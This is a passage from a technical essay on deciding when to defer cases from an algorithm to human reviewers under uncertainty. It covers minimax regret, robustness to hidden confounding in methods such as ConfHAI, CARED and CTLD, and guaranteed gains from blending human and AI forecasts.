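$$\min_{r,\,t}\; t\quad\text{subject to}\quad A^*_k-A(r,h^k)\le t\;\;\text{for } k=1,\dots,K,\qquad 0\le r_g\le 1.$$

A continuous joint set is harder, because $A^*$ changes with the reviewer. Manski avoids this in a study of drug doses by reversing the order of two maximizations. He fixes an alternative decision, finds the patients' responses for which its advantage is greatest, and repeats this for every alternative. Each step is a linear program. In deferral, the alternatives are the rules that defer some set of whole groups. Ten groups have 1,024 such sets, so even finding the largest regret of one rule takes 1,024 linear programs.

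Fictitious play is an alternative when there are too many rules or reviewers to list. The designer and nature play their game over many rounds, now with regret as the score. In each round, the designer uses the best rule for the average of the reviewers nature has picked so far. Nature then picks the reviewer with the largest regret under the average of the designer's rules so far. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages approach a solution in any game of this kind with finitely many moves.

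The interval example takes three rounds:

1. The designer starts by deferring nothing. Nature picks the 90% reviewer, which gives a regret of 0.10.
2. The best response to a 90% reviewer is to defer everything, so the average share is now one half. At that share, the regret is 0.05 with the 90% reviewer and 0.10 with the 60% reviewer, and nature picks the latter.
3. Nature's picks now average 75%, so the designer defers nothing and the average share falls to one third. The regret is 0.067 with either reviewer. If nature breaks the tie by picking 90%, its picks average exactly 80%.

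Each round also produces two bounds on the lowest achievable worst-case regret. The upper bound is the largest regret of the designer's average rule, and the lower bound is the lowest average regret that any rule could achieve against nature's mixture. Both are now 0.067, so the designer can stop. In larger problems the bounds may converge slowly, but the gap between them always shows how far the current rule's worst-case regret could be above the minimum.

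### Treating like cases differently

Under a random split, two patients with identical X-rays may get answers from different decision-makers. If the reviewer turns out to be right only 60% of the time, the patients sent to the reviewer had a worse chance of a correct answer than the others, for no medical reason. Manski reports that people accept diversification in investment but find it controversial in the treatment of humans.

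Manski replies that a random split treats people equally beforehand, though not afterwards, because everyone has the same chance of each treatment. Societies accept this in tax audits, jury service and clinical trials. Manski also imagines a fatal disease with two possible cures, only one of which works. If everyone gets the same cure, they are treated equally both before and after, but everyone may die, while an even split is certain to save half. The comparison is less persuasive for deferral, because leaving every case to the model guarantees 80% accuracy and a split risks some of that accuracy for a possible gain.

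Random deferral can also be defended as a way to learn the reviewer's accuracy. The deferred cases are a random sample of the group, so once their true labels arrive, they give an unbiased estimate of that accuracy. If the rule never defers, the designer gets no such evidence, and the interval may stay wide indefinitely.

Manski illustrates the process with invented figures for a school district that is considering a summer programme before high school. Students currently complete 2.7 of the four high school grades on average. Nobody knows what the average would be with the programme, so the interval is 0 to 4, and the rule enrols 32.5% of students. Each year's results narrow the interval, and the share enrolled rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%, once the results show that the programme's average is 3.1 grades, above the current 2.7.

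This reply justifies some random deferral but not the particular share $r^*$, since a smaller sample might be enough to measure the reviewer's accuracy. The designer could also have the reviewer answer a random sample of cases but still act on the model's answers. This would use the reviewer's time, but nobody would be affected by a weak reviewer's mistakes.

### Options that change the choice without being chosen

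Regret depends on the best available option, so adding an option can change the choice even if the designer would never pick the new one. Anderson and Zachary note that this weakness has been familiar since Savage's 1951 paper. Suppose the designer must send a whole group one way, and the reviewer is either weak or strong. A supplier then offers an AI assistant that helps strong reviewers and confuses weak ones:

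| Who answers | Accuracy if the reviewer is weak | Accuracy if the reviewer is strong | Largest regret without the assistant | Largest regret with the assistant on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 80% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Reviewer | 65% | 90% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Reviewer with assistant | 50% | 98% | – | 0.30 |

Without the assistant as an option, the model has the lowest maximum regret. Once the assistant is added, the reviewer alone has the lowest, although the accuracies of the model and the reviewer have not changed. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for a contract could exploit this by submitting proposals designed to shift the choice. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out that adding or removing options does not change how maximin ranks the others.

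Defenders of minimax regret can answer that the assistant is relevant because it shows how much accuracy is available with a strong reviewer. The criterion also satisfies a weaker condition, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses as an axiom. Adding an option cannot change the choice among the existing options if one of them is at least as good as the new one in every possible state. Only an option that would be strictly best with some possible reviewer can change that choice. With one model and one reviewer, the options are the shares from 0 to 1, so the problem arises only when the designer adds or removes a reviewer, a tool or a constraint.

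A cap on the reviewer's time is such a constraint. Suppose the reviewer in the main example can take at most 20% of cases. If the designer measures regret against the best rule that respects the cap, the minimax regret rule defers 6.7% of cases. If the comparison also includes rules that exceed the cap, the minimax regret rule defers the full 20%. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, raise the same question for decisions over time, where it is unclear whether opportunities that have already passed should still count. The narrower comparison makes more sense when nobody can change the cap, because rules that exceed it were never available. If the organisation chose the cap, the wider comparison also measures the loss from that staffing decision.

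## Deferral when reviewers act on information missing from the records

So far, the designer could test the model on cases with known correct answers, and most of the uncertainty concerned the reviewer. Decisions about actions rarely allow such a test. A hospital's records show how each patient fared under the treatment a doctor chose, but not how the same patient would have fared under another one. The designer has to infer how well an algorithm would do from the results of the doctors' choices. This inference can be wrong if the doctors acted on facts that nobody recorded. Gao and Yin's deferral method for this problem, ConfHAI, treats the reviewers' past results as known and guards against the worst case for the algorithm.

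### How unrecorded facts flatter an algorithm

A hidden confounder is a fact that influences both the choice of action and its outcome but is missing from the records. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) gives the well-known example of hormone replacement therapy. An observational study suggested that the treatment cut coronary heart disease by 40–50%. In a parallel randomized trial, heart disease was so much more common among the treated women that researchers had to stop the hormone arm early, and prescriptions then fell by 80%.

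Hidden confounders can bias an estimate in either direction. If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, it looks less effective than it is. If they give it only to the patients who will benefit most, it looks effective for everyone. The second error is more dangerous for deferral because it can lead a designer to replace skilled reviewers with an algorithm that lacks their information.

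*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier method that is open to this error. The method uses records of past human choices and their results to train a deferral rule together with a policy that picks an action for each case. In one of the paper's examples, a lender knows which interest rate each customer got and the resulting profit or loss. ConfHAI adds protection against hidden confounders, which the earlier method lacks.

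Gao and Yin illustrate the problem with a toy example in which a lower risk is better. With a confounding strength of $\gamma=0.3$, the naive estimate of the algorithm's risk is −1.6, while its true risk is −1.0 and the human's is −1.2. A system that uses the naive estimate assigns the case to the algorithm, although the human has the lower true risk.

The following 100 patients reproduce these figures. Their records are identical, but the doctor can often tell who will benefit from treatment.

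| Patients | Number the doctor treats | Risk if treated | Risk if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of type A | 40 | −2 | 0 |
| 50 of type B | 10 | 0 | −1 |

The doctor treats type A with probability $0.5+\gamma$, or 80%, and type B with probability 20%. Of the 50 treated patients, 40 are type A, so the average recorded risk under treatment is −1.6. An algorithm cannot tell the types apart. If it treated everyone, half its patients would be type B and the average risk would be −1.0, compared with the doctor's average of −1.2 over all 100 patients.

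The doctor's skill makes the algorithm look better than it is. If the doctor had no hidden information ($\gamma=0$), the naive estimate for the algorithm would correctly be −1.0. As $\gamma$ rises, the doctor's results improve, but the algorithm's estimated results improve even faster. The naive comparison therefore favours the algorithm at every $\gamma$, although the doctor is better whenever $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.17.

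### The marginal sensitivity model

No amount of data can reveal how much doctors relied on unrecorded facts, so the designer has to assume a limit. ConfHAI uses the marginal sensitivity model, which Tan proposed in 2006. Let $e(x)$ be the probability of an action for patients whose records show $x$, and $e(x,u)$ the probability for those who also share the hidden facts $u$. The records give an estimate of $e(x)$ but not of $e(x,u)$. The model assumes that

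$$\frac1\Gamma\;\le\;\frac{e(x,u)/(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)/(1-e(x))}\;\le\;\Gamma .$$

Knowing the hidden facts can thus multiply or divide the odds of the action by at most $\Gamma$. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* that $\Gamma=1$ means no hidden confounding, and a large $\Gamma$ means the records explain the choice of action poorly. In the toy population, half of all patients get treatment, so the recorded odds are 1 to 1. The doctor treats type A with odds of 4 to 1 and type B with odds of 1 to 4, so the true $\Gamma$ is 4.

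The limit on the odds also limits the weight each record can have. If a doctor treats only 20% of a type of patient, each treated patient of that type must represent five patients. The correct weight is therefore $1/e(x,u)$, which is 1.25 for a treated patient of type A and 5 for one of type B. With these weights, the 40 treated patients of type A together represent 50 people, as do the 10 of type B, and the average risk under treatment is −1.0, which is the correct value.

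The designer cannot compute these weights without knowing the types, but can bound them. A weight equals one plus the inverse of the odds, and $\Gamma$ limits how far the true odds can be from the recorded ones. The weight $W_i$ of record $i$ must therefore satisfy

$$1+\frac1\Gamma\Big(\frac1{e_i}-1\Big)\;\le\;W_i\;\le\;1+\Gamma\Big(\frac1{e_i}-1\Big),$$

where $e_i$ is the recorded probability of the action that patient $i$ received. With $e_i=0.5$ and $\Gamma=4$, the weight lies between 1.25 and 5. These intervals form a box set, this time over weights and not over a reviewer's accuracies. Kallus and Zhou also allow a total budget, which stops all the weights from being extreme at once.

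In the worst case for treating everyone, the 40 good results get the lowest weight and the 10 poor results get the highest, so the weighted average is −1.0. This is worse than the doctor's −1.2, so the case goes to the doctor.

### The objective and the algorithm

Let $r(x)$ be the probability that the rule defers a case with data $x$, and $\pi(t\mid x)$ the probability that the algorithm picks action $t$ when it keeps the case. Record $i$ contains the patient's data $X_i$, the action taken $T_i$ and the resulting risk $Y_i$. The minimax objective can then be written as

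$$\min_{\pi,r}\;\max_W\;\sum_t\frac{\sum_{i:T_i=t}W_i\,(1-r(X_i))\,\pi(t\mid X_i)\,Y_i}{\sum_{i:T_i=t}W_i}\;+\;\frac1n\sum_i r(X_i)\,\big(Y_i+C(X_i)\big).$$

The first sum estimates the risk on the cases that the algorithm keeps, and the second estimates the risk on those that go to a human. $C$ is an optional extra cost of human review. The uncertain weights appear only in the first sum, because the records already show how the human did on each recorded case.

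A higher $\Gamma$ raises the algorithm's worst-case risk but leaves the estimate for the human unchanged, so it favours deferral. By contrast, the maximin rule for a box set of reviewers tends to leave more cases to the model as uncertainty grows.

ConfHAI solves the problem in alternating steps:

1. Estimate the probability of each recorded action and compute the limits on every weight for the chosen $\Gamma$.
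2. For the current policy and deferral rule, compute $(1-r(X_i))\,\pi(T_i\mid X_i)\,Y_i$ for each record, and sort the records that share an action by this value.
3. Find the worst weights for each action with a line search.
4. Hold these weights fixed and take a gradient step that changes the policy and the deferral rule so as to lower the objective.
5. Return to step 2 until the objective stops improving.

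Sorting the records by value makes the third step easy. Giving a record more weight raises a weighted average exactly when the record's value is above that average. The worst weights are therefore at their lower limit for records below some cut-off and at their upper limit for records above it, so the search only has to find the cut-off.

Suppose five treated patients have values of −3, −2, −1, 0 and 1, with a recorded treatment probability of 50% and $\Gamma=2$. Each weight then lies between 1.5 and 3. If every patient has a weight of 3, the weighted average is −1. Lowering the first patient's weight to 1.5 raises the average to −0.78. Lowering the first two weights gives −0.63, the first three −0.57 and the first four −0.67. The average rises and then falls, so the search can stop at the first drop and take −0.57 as the maximum.

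The gradient steps are less reliable. The worst-case weights change whenever the policy changes, and the objective may have several local minima, so the procedure can stop at a rule that is not the best.

### When the system does at least as well as its reviewers

Kallus and Zhou's original method compares policies with a fixed baseline, such as treating nobody, and doesn't include deferral to a human. It chooses the policy with the largest improvement over the baseline that holds for every permitted set of weights. They prove that the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks as the number of records grows. ConfHAI extends this guarantee to human-AI teams.

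Deferring every case is always an option, and if the objective adds no penalty for review, the risk of doing so is the reviewers' average risk in the records. The solution that minimizes worst-case risk therefore has a worst-case risk no higher than this average. If the true weights lie within the limits, the team's true risk is no higher than its worst-case risk, so the team does at least as well as the reviewers did, apart from sampling error. If the minimum worst-case risk is clearly below the reviewers' average, the designer can expect the team to do better than the reviewers.

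The guarantee holds only if $\Gamma$ is at least as large as the true strength of the confounding. Every action must have had some chance of being chosen for every kind of patient, since otherwise the records contain no evidence about how that action affects those patients. Outcomes must be bounded, and the policy and deferral rule must come from a limited class, such as logistic functions or decision trees of bounded depth, because a more flexible class could fit noise in the data.

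Kallus and Zhou tested their version on the hormone therapy data. They trained policies on partly synthetic data based on the observational study and evaluated them on the randomized trial. Policies that ignored hidden confounding did harm, while the robust policy could improve on the baseline. This result supports using worst-case weights, but it isn't evidence for the deferral part of ConfHAI.

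### If Γ is too low or too high

The table uses the toy population to show the effect of the designer picking the wrong $\Gamma$. It gives the algorithm's worst-case risk for treating everyone, first with the original doctor and then with one who has less hidden information ($\gamma=0.1$). The algorithm's true risk is −1.0 in both rows.

| Doctor | True Γ | Doctor's risk | Assumed Γ = 1 | Γ = 1.5 | Γ = 2 | Γ = 4 |
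|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma=0.3$ | 4 | −1.2 | −1.6 | −1.45 | −1.33 | −1.0 |
| $\gamma=0.1$ | 1.5 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −1.0 | −0.86 | −0.55 |

With the better-informed doctor, the system automates if the assumed $\Gamma$ is below about 2.7, and the average risk is then −1.0 when it could have been −1.2. The less informed doctor is worse than the algorithm, so the system should automate. But if the assumed $\Gamma$ is 2 or 4, it sends these patients to the doctor, and the risk is −0.9 when it could have been −1.0.

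If $\Gamma$ is too high, the team gives up possible gains but still does as well as the doctor. Setting it too low is riskier because the team can then do worse than the doctor alone. A cautious designer would therefore choose a high value, even though this means more human work.

Designers usually choose $\Gamma$ by comparison with recorded factors. They can leave out one factor, such as age, measure how much the estimated odds of treatment change, and ask whether an unrecorded factor could plausibly matter more. Ghoummaid and Shalit, in *When to Act and When to Ask*, suggest setting $\Gamma$ by the share of cases the organisation can defer. This is practical, but a $\Gamma$ chosen to fit the reviewers' available time may be below the true value, and the guarantee would then not hold.

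### Experiments with simulated decisions

Gao and Yin tested their methods on a synthetic population, home-loan data, a stroke trial and answers from five annotators. They report that their approach improves the performance of human-AI teams. The stroke trial assigned treatment at random, so its data cannot contain doctors' choices based on information missing from the records, and an experimenter has to simulate those choices.

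The synthetic test has become a common benchmark, repeated in two later papers. Each patient has five recorded features and one hidden fact, whether treatment would help. A simulated human uses both to decide whom to treat, and the true $\Gamma$ is about 12. If the recorded features suggest an even chance of treatment, the human treats 92% of the patients whom treatment would help and 8% of the others. A deferral method therefore has to account for how much this human knows that isn't in the records.

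Ghoummaid and Shalit ran ten trials, each with 2,000 training and 10,000 test patients, and varied the assumed $\Gamma$ from about 1 to 55. ConfHAI did better than the simulated human only when the assumed value was near the true one, and for many other values it did noticeably worse. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding* and also found that ConfHAI did worse when the assumed value was far from 12.

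The theory predicts the poor results at low values of $\Gamma$. At high values, ConfHAI should at worst match the human, so any worse result must come from sampling error or the optimization. Large weights are a likely cause. If doctors chose an action for only 5% of similar patients, its ordinary weight is 20, but with $\Gamma=12$ it can reach 229. A few unusual patients can then dominate the estimate. Hess and colleagues criticize Kallus and Zhou's method for the same instability.

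Ghoummaid and Shalit point to another weakness of ConfHAI. It makes poor use of records in which the policy being evaluated would probably not have taken the recorded action, because it has no separate model to predict the outcome of the action the policy would have taken instead.

Another experiment used data from the Infant Health and Development Program, a trial of childcare and home visits for premature infants with low birth weight. The infants' characteristics were real, but the experimenters simulated the outcomes and hid one characteristic from the algorithms. They also constructed an expert who always chose correctly if the mother had worked during pregnancy, which was true in 59% of cases. A good deferral rule should send most of those cases to this expert. ConfHAI deferred only a small share of all cases and began to improve only when the assumed $\Gamma$ was close to the true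 one.

This is consistent with the finding that a higher $\Gamma$ tends to favour deferral, because that finding concerns how the rule changes with $\Gamma$, not how many cases it defers overall. But it does show that worst-case weights alone do not necessarily produce a rule that identifies the cases the expert handles well.

Both papers introduced competing methods, and each found that its own did best. Their results also conflict for CARED, Ghoummaid and Shalit's method. In Ghoummaid and Shalit's synthetic test, it beat the human at every assumed $\Gamma$, while Li and colleagues report that it deteriorated significantly when $\Gamma$ was wrong. These tests are therefore weak evidence about which method is best. The finding that ConfHAI is sensitive to $\Gamma$ is more credible, although it still comes from simulated decisions and outcomes. Both papers report it, and Gao answered Ghoummaid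 and Shalit's questions about how to implement the method.

### Bounding the outcomes instead of the weights

Box limits on weights are also more pessimistic than the marginal sensitivity model requires. In the toy population, doctors treated half of all patients, so the weights of the treated patients must average exactly 2. The worst weights for $\Gamma=2$ are 1.5 for the 40 good results and 3 for the 10 poor ones. These average only 1.8, so no real doctor could have produced them. If we require an average of 2, the worst-case risk is −1.4 instead of −1.33.

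Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, use this kind of restriction for every type of patient in the records. Their interval is never wider than the one from an earlier analysis that limits only each weight separately. With good enough estimates, it converges to the sharp bounds, the tightest that the data and the assumed $\Gamma$ allow. Hess and colleagues derive a formula for the sharp worst-case value of a whole policy, so training needs no search for the worst weights at every step. Their method has no option to defer.

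CARED applies sharp bounds to deferral. For each patient, it estimates the lowest and highest possible average outcome under each action. The penalty for choosing an action is the largest amount by which the other action could have done better. The penalty for deferring is based on comparing the recorded outcome of the expert's choice with what the other action might have achieved. CARED then trains on these penalties using a version of Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss.

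Li and colleagues object that a single recorded outcome is too noisy for this purpose. In their example, where higher outcomes are better, the expected outcome is between 5 and 15 without treatment and between 8 and 18 with it. When the expert chose treatment, CARED's cost of deferral is $5-17=-12$ for a patient whose outcome was 17 but $5-9=-4$ for one whose outcome was 9, although the two patients otherwise look identical in the records.

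Li and colleagues' own method, CTLD, bases the training target for deferral on how much the two intervals overlap. Here the overlap runs from 8 to 15 and the combined range from 5 to 18, so the target probability of deferral is $7/13$, or 54%, whatever the patient's result. On the premature-infant data, CTLD deferred less than a third as many cases as CARED and achieved better outcomes.

This target measures only the algorithm's uncertainty, not the expert's success with similar patients, so an expert who does badly on cases where the algorithm is uncertain would still receive them. ConfHAI and CARED have an advantage in that situation because both use the expert's recorded results.

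### Different reviewers and new reviewers

ConfHAIPerson, Gao and Yin's personalized version, chooses among several human decision-makers as well as between human and algorithm. This can help if one doctor is good with elderly patients and another with children. But the records show how each patient fared only with the doctor who saw them, so the designer needs to know how patients were assigned to estimate how another doctor would have done. If a hospital assigns them at random, each doctor sees a fair sample of patients. If a senior doctor instead gets the patients who look most ill, and nobody records this impression, that doctor's results will look too poor, and hidden confounding will affect the human side of the comparison too.

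ConfHAI and ConfHAIPerson both use reviewers' recorded performance to predict their future performance. Ghoummaid and Shalit state the same limitation for their own method, which cannot be applied directly to a different expert and assumes that experts will act the same way once the system is in use. They note that introducing such a system might change how experts behave.

Suppose a new doctor takes over in the toy population, has no hidden information and treats half of the patients at random. The new doctor's average risk is −0.75, compared with −1.0 for the algorithm and −1.2 for the previous doctor. ConfHAI still defers to the new doctor, because the records contain only the previous doctor's results. A higher $\Gamma$ makes this worse, since it protects against errors about the algorithm by relying more on the reviewer.

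A designer who is unsure about both sides needs an uncertainty set for each. In the toy population, deferral has the lower worst-case risk only if the new doctor's risk is certain to be below −1.0, that is, less than 0.2 worse than the previous doctor's. Records of past decisions cannot establish this, so the designer needs evidence about the new doctor.

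## Combining two judgments when the quality of one is uncertain

The rules so far assign each case to one decision-maker and ignore the other. When the answer is a number, such as a forecast, a team can instead combine two judgments into one estimate. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (ICML 2026), Byun and Wilder study when a person can be sure of benefiting from an AI's prediction. The person knows how accurate their own judgment is but not how accurate the AI's is, because the model may be new or the task unlike earlier ones.

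One of their examples is a scientist who asks a language model to forecast the results of possible experiments. The scientist can easily collect many forecasts and compare them with their own expectations, but would have to run the experiments to learn how accurate the forecasts are.

### What the person knows about the AI

Let $\theta$ be the true value, such as the size of an experimental effect, $H$ the person's estimate and $M$ the AI's. Each estimate is a multiple of $\theta$ plus random noise, and the two noise terms may be correlated. All the variables are normally distributed with mean zero. Byun and Wilder scale $H$ so that the best prediction of $\theta$ from $H$ alone is $H$ itself.

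Three variances and three covariances describe this model completely. The uncertainty set fixes all of them except $\text{Cov}(\theta,M)$, the AI's covariance with the truth. Byun and Wilder expect that guaranteed gains would be even harder to obtain if the other five were uncertain too.

They require guaranteed improvement over the person alone, with a strictly lower expected squared error for at least one member of the set. The person's error is the same for every member of the set, so the rule with the largest guaranteed gain is also the minimax rule for squared error.

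Only weighted sums of the two estimates need to be considered. Any other rule is a weighted sum plus a remainder uncorrelated with both estimates. Byun and Wilder prove that this remainder adds the same amount of error for every member of the set, so dropping it always reduces the error.

### The exact condition for a guaranteed gain

Suppose the person adds $b$ times the AI's estimate to their own. Their expected squared error changes by

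$$b^2\,\text{Var}(M)-2b\,\text{Cov}(\theta-H,\,M).$$

The first term is the error added by using a noisy estimate. The second reduces the error if the AI's estimate tends to be high where the person's is too low. An AI that only repeats the person's view has no covariance with $\theta-H$, so it adds nothing, however accurate it is.

To isolate what the AI adds, Byun and Wilder subtract the part of its estimate that the person's estimate already predicts. This leaves the residual

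$$r=M-\frac{\text{Cov}(H,M)}{\text{Var}(H)}\,H.$$

The best prediction from both estimates is $H+\beta r$, where $\beta=\text{Cov}(r,\theta)/\text{Var}(r)$. A person who knew $\beta$ could gain whenever it isn't zero. If it were negative, they would subtract some of the residual. A person who doesn't know $\beta$ must at least know its sign to be sure of gaining. If every value in the uncertainty set is positive, they can safely use the smallest.

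Let $\delta$ be the lowest value of $\text{Cov}(\theta,M)$ in the set, and $\gamma$ the highest value of $\text{Cov}(H,M\mid\theta)$, the covariance of the two parties' errors. Byun and Wilder prove that some positive weight on the AI is certain to help if and only if

$$\gamma<\delta\,\frac{\text{Var}(H\mid\theta)}{\text{Var}(H)}.$$

The largest reduction in squared error that a rule of the form $H+bM$ can then guarantee is

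$$\frac{\Big(\delta\,\dfrac{\text{Var}(H\mid\theta)}{\text{Var}(H)}-\gamma\Big)^2}{\text{Var}(M)}.$$

The ratio $\text{Var}(H\mid\theta)/\text{Var}(H)$ is the share of the variance in the person's estimates that is noise. This share is small for an accurate person, so they have little to gain from an AI that makes similar errors. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any positive $\delta$ is enough.

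For example, let the truth and the AI's estimate each have variance 1. Let $\text{Var}(H)=0.5$ and $\text{Var}(H\mid\theta)=0.25$, so the person's squared error is 0.5. If the AI's estimate has a covariance of at least $\delta=0.3$ with the truth, the threshold for $\gamma$ is $0.3\times0.25/0.5=0.15$.

| Error covariance $\gamma$ | Weight on the AI's estimate | Guaranteed gain | Highest possible squared error |
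|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.4375 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.15 or more | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

At $\delta=0.3$, the threshold of 0.15 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.31. Some positive correlation is therefore acceptable, but it greatly reduces the gain. Using the residual instead of the raw AI estimate slightly raises the guaranteed gain in the second row, from 0.01 to about 0.011.

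The proof also leads to a simpler form of the condition. Within this uncertainty set, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are linked, because $\text{Cov}(H,M)$ is fixed and has to come from either shared accuracy or shared error. Substituting one into the other reduces the condition to

$$\text{Cov}(H,M)<\delta.$$

The AI must covary more with the truth than with the person. The person can measure the left-hand side without knowing the true values, by collecting both estimates on many cases, and has to assume only $\delta$. If $\delta$ is too high, the guarantee fails. In the second row of the table, an AI whose true covariance is 0.1 instead of at least 0.3 would raise the squared error from 0.50 to 0.53.

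The guarantee applies only to the comparison with the person, so the blend can still do worse than the AI alone. If the AI's covariance with the truth in that row were 0.8, the blend's squared error would be 0.39, compared with 0.36 for the AI's estimate alone, suitably scaled. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern in a tournament for predicting the success of new ventures. Combining the best human's ranking with the best language model's gave a correlation of 0.67 with the actual outcomes, which was lower than the model's alone.

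### Earlier work with known accuracies

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) asked when a person and a machine classify images better together than two people or two machines do. They derived a correlation condition that applies when the accuracies and correlations are known. On 4,800 images, the correlation between human and machine scores for the same true label was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people. Image classifiers can therefore make fairly different errors from people.

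When both parties' quality and the correlation between their errors are known, more correlation can help. In the model of Steyvers and colleagues, correlation lowers the pair's accuracy only up to a limit that depends on how unequal the parties are. If one distinguishes the labels half as well as the other, the limit is 0.5, and further increases in correlation make the pair more accurate. The combination rule can then use the weaker party's answers to estimate much of the noise in the stronger party's answers and subtract it. A person who doesn't know the AI's quality can't safely do this, because they don't know whether to add or subtract the AI's answer.

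Byun and Wilder also extend their result to estimates that are not normally distributed. They assume that the AI's estimate rises on average by at least some fixed amount for each unit increase in the truth, and that the AI's expected error never rises as the person's error rises. Some positive weight on the AI's residual then lowers the squared error throughout the set. This is only a sufficient condition, and it gives no threshold for positively correlated errors.

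### Overruling the person on yes-or-no decisions

A scientist may only need to decide whether to run an experiment. In Byun and Wilder's version of this problem, the experiment succeeds if $\theta$ is at least $\tau$, and it costs a fraction $c$ of what a success is worth. The scientist should run it if the probability of success is at least $c$.

Good news from the AI does not always raise this probability. If the expected effect is below $\tau$, success depends on an upward surprise. The AI's estimate reduces the uncertainty about the effect, which makes surprises rarer, and this can outweigh a small rise in the expected effect. The joint rule therefore uses two cautious limits on the probability of success, where $b$ is the smallest possible value of $\beta$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution:

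- The lower limit is $\Phi\big((H+br-\tau)/\sigma_b\big)$ if $r\ge0$ and $H+br\ge\tau$, and 0 otherwise.
- The upper limit is $\Phi\big((H+br-\tau)/\sigma_H\big)$ if $r<0$ and $H+br<\tau$, and 1 otherwise.

Here $\sigma_H^2$ is the variance of the truth given the person's estimate, and $\sigma_b^2=\sigma_H^2-b^2\,\text{Var}(r)$. The rule runs the experiment if the lower limit is at least $c$ and cancels it if the upper limit is at most $c$. Otherwise, the person's decision stands. So the rule overrules the person only when doing so is right for every member of the uncertainty set. Byun and Wilder prove that its expected payoff is never below the person's, under the same condition on $\gamma$ as before.

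With the figures from the second row of the table, $b$ is about 0.11. Let $\tau=0$ and $c=0.6$. A scientist whose own estimate is 0.1 puts the chance of success at 56% and would not run the experiment. The rule reverses this decision if the AI's residual is at least 0.71.

Cancelling takes much stronger evidence. A scientist with an estimate of 0.25 puts the chance of success at 64% and would go ahead. If the residual is −1, the chance is at most 58% for every member of the uncertainty set, so cancelling would be safe. But $H+br$ is still above zero, so the rule's upper limit is 1 and the experiment goes ahead. The rule cancels only if the residual is below about −2.3. It is therefore safe but more cautious than the uncertainty set requires.

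### Human and AI errors in forecasting data

Byun and Wilder first simulated people and AIs whose estimates equal the truth plus noise. Here, the condition holds when the error correlation is below the ratio of the person's noise to the AI's, both measured as standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8 and AI noise of 1.5, the person's noise must exceed 1.2. Even when the person is as noisy as the AI, the gain is under 1% of the person's squared error. Consistent with this, the simulations showed significant gains only for very noisy people.

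The simulated rule estimated the AI's contribution from 500 cases with known true values and then halved the estimate, rather than starting from an assumed $\delta$. Halving is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't give a strict guarantee, and the estimate requires the costly labelled cases that the theory is meant to do without.

In the tests on real forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 181 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark about future events, and its GPT-5-mini predicted the results of 43 survey experiments from the programme Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS). The table compares the person's forecasts, rescaled as in the theory, with the robust blend.

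| Data and instructions to the AI | Error correlation | AI's squared error | Person's squared error | Blend's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, ordinary | 0.963 | 0.451 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| ForecastBench, contrarian | 0.498 | 0.216 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
| TESS, ordinary | 0.216 | 0.0285 | 0.00524 | 0.00510 |
| TESS, contrarian | −0.338 | 0.0351 | 0.00524 | 0.00490 |

Byun and Wilder tried several prompts intended to make the AI's errors differ from people's. In one, they gave the model a summary of human forecasts and told it to estimate and correct their error. In others, they asked it to reason differently from its own first attempt, to reason differently from a human forecaster, or to ignore background information. On ForecastBench, the correlation was slightly higher with these four prompts (0.966 to 0.995) than with the ordinary prompt.

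The contrarian prompt told the model to give an unreasonable forecast in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. On TESS, this produced the only negative correlation among 12 combinations of prompt and dataset. In that case, the blend's error was 0.00490, about 6.5% below the person's 0.00524.

The contrarian forecasts on TESS were less accurate than the ordinary ones but more useful in the blend. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that in groups of forecasters, a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one. With ordinary forecasts, the blend's error was still 2.7% below the person's despite the positive correlation, as the exact condition allows. Byun and Wilder give no margins of error for these small gains.

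They explain the small gains on TESS by the person's much lower squared error, 0.0052 against 0.0285 for the AI. But the person's figure is for rescaled forecasts, while the AI's is for raw ones. The person's raw error was 0.0104. A related study, *large language models can predict results social science experiments*, found that GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the true effects but systematically overstated their size. Rescaling would correct much of this overstatement, so the AI may be able to contribute more than its raw error suggests.

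### Problems with the ForecastBench figures

The correlation of 0.963 deserves much less weight than the TESS results, because the human forecasts in Byun and Wilder's data have a raw squared error of 0.514. Always answering 50% would give 0.25, and *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.096 for the median expert forecast and 0.121 for the median forecast of the general public. Individual forecasts are usually less accurate than a median, but this can hardly explain an error twice that of a constant 50%.

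Another oddity is that the AI's error fell by more than half, from 0.451 to 0.216, when the prompt asked for an unreasonable forecast. Reversed outcomes in the data would produce both oddities. A forecaster who gave 80% to every event that happened and 20% to every event that didn't would have a squared error of 0.04, or 0.64 with the outcomes reversed. The paper doesn't explain the high error, which may have another cause.

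Yes-or-no questions also make forecasters' raw errors more alike than their judgments. If the event happens, every forecast below 100% is too low, and if it doesn't, every forecast above zero is too high, so two forecasters' errors have the same sign on every question. If neither forecaster is too high or too low on average, their raw errors cannot be negatively correlated. The theory's $\gamma$ avoids this because it compares forecasts only among questions with the same outcome.

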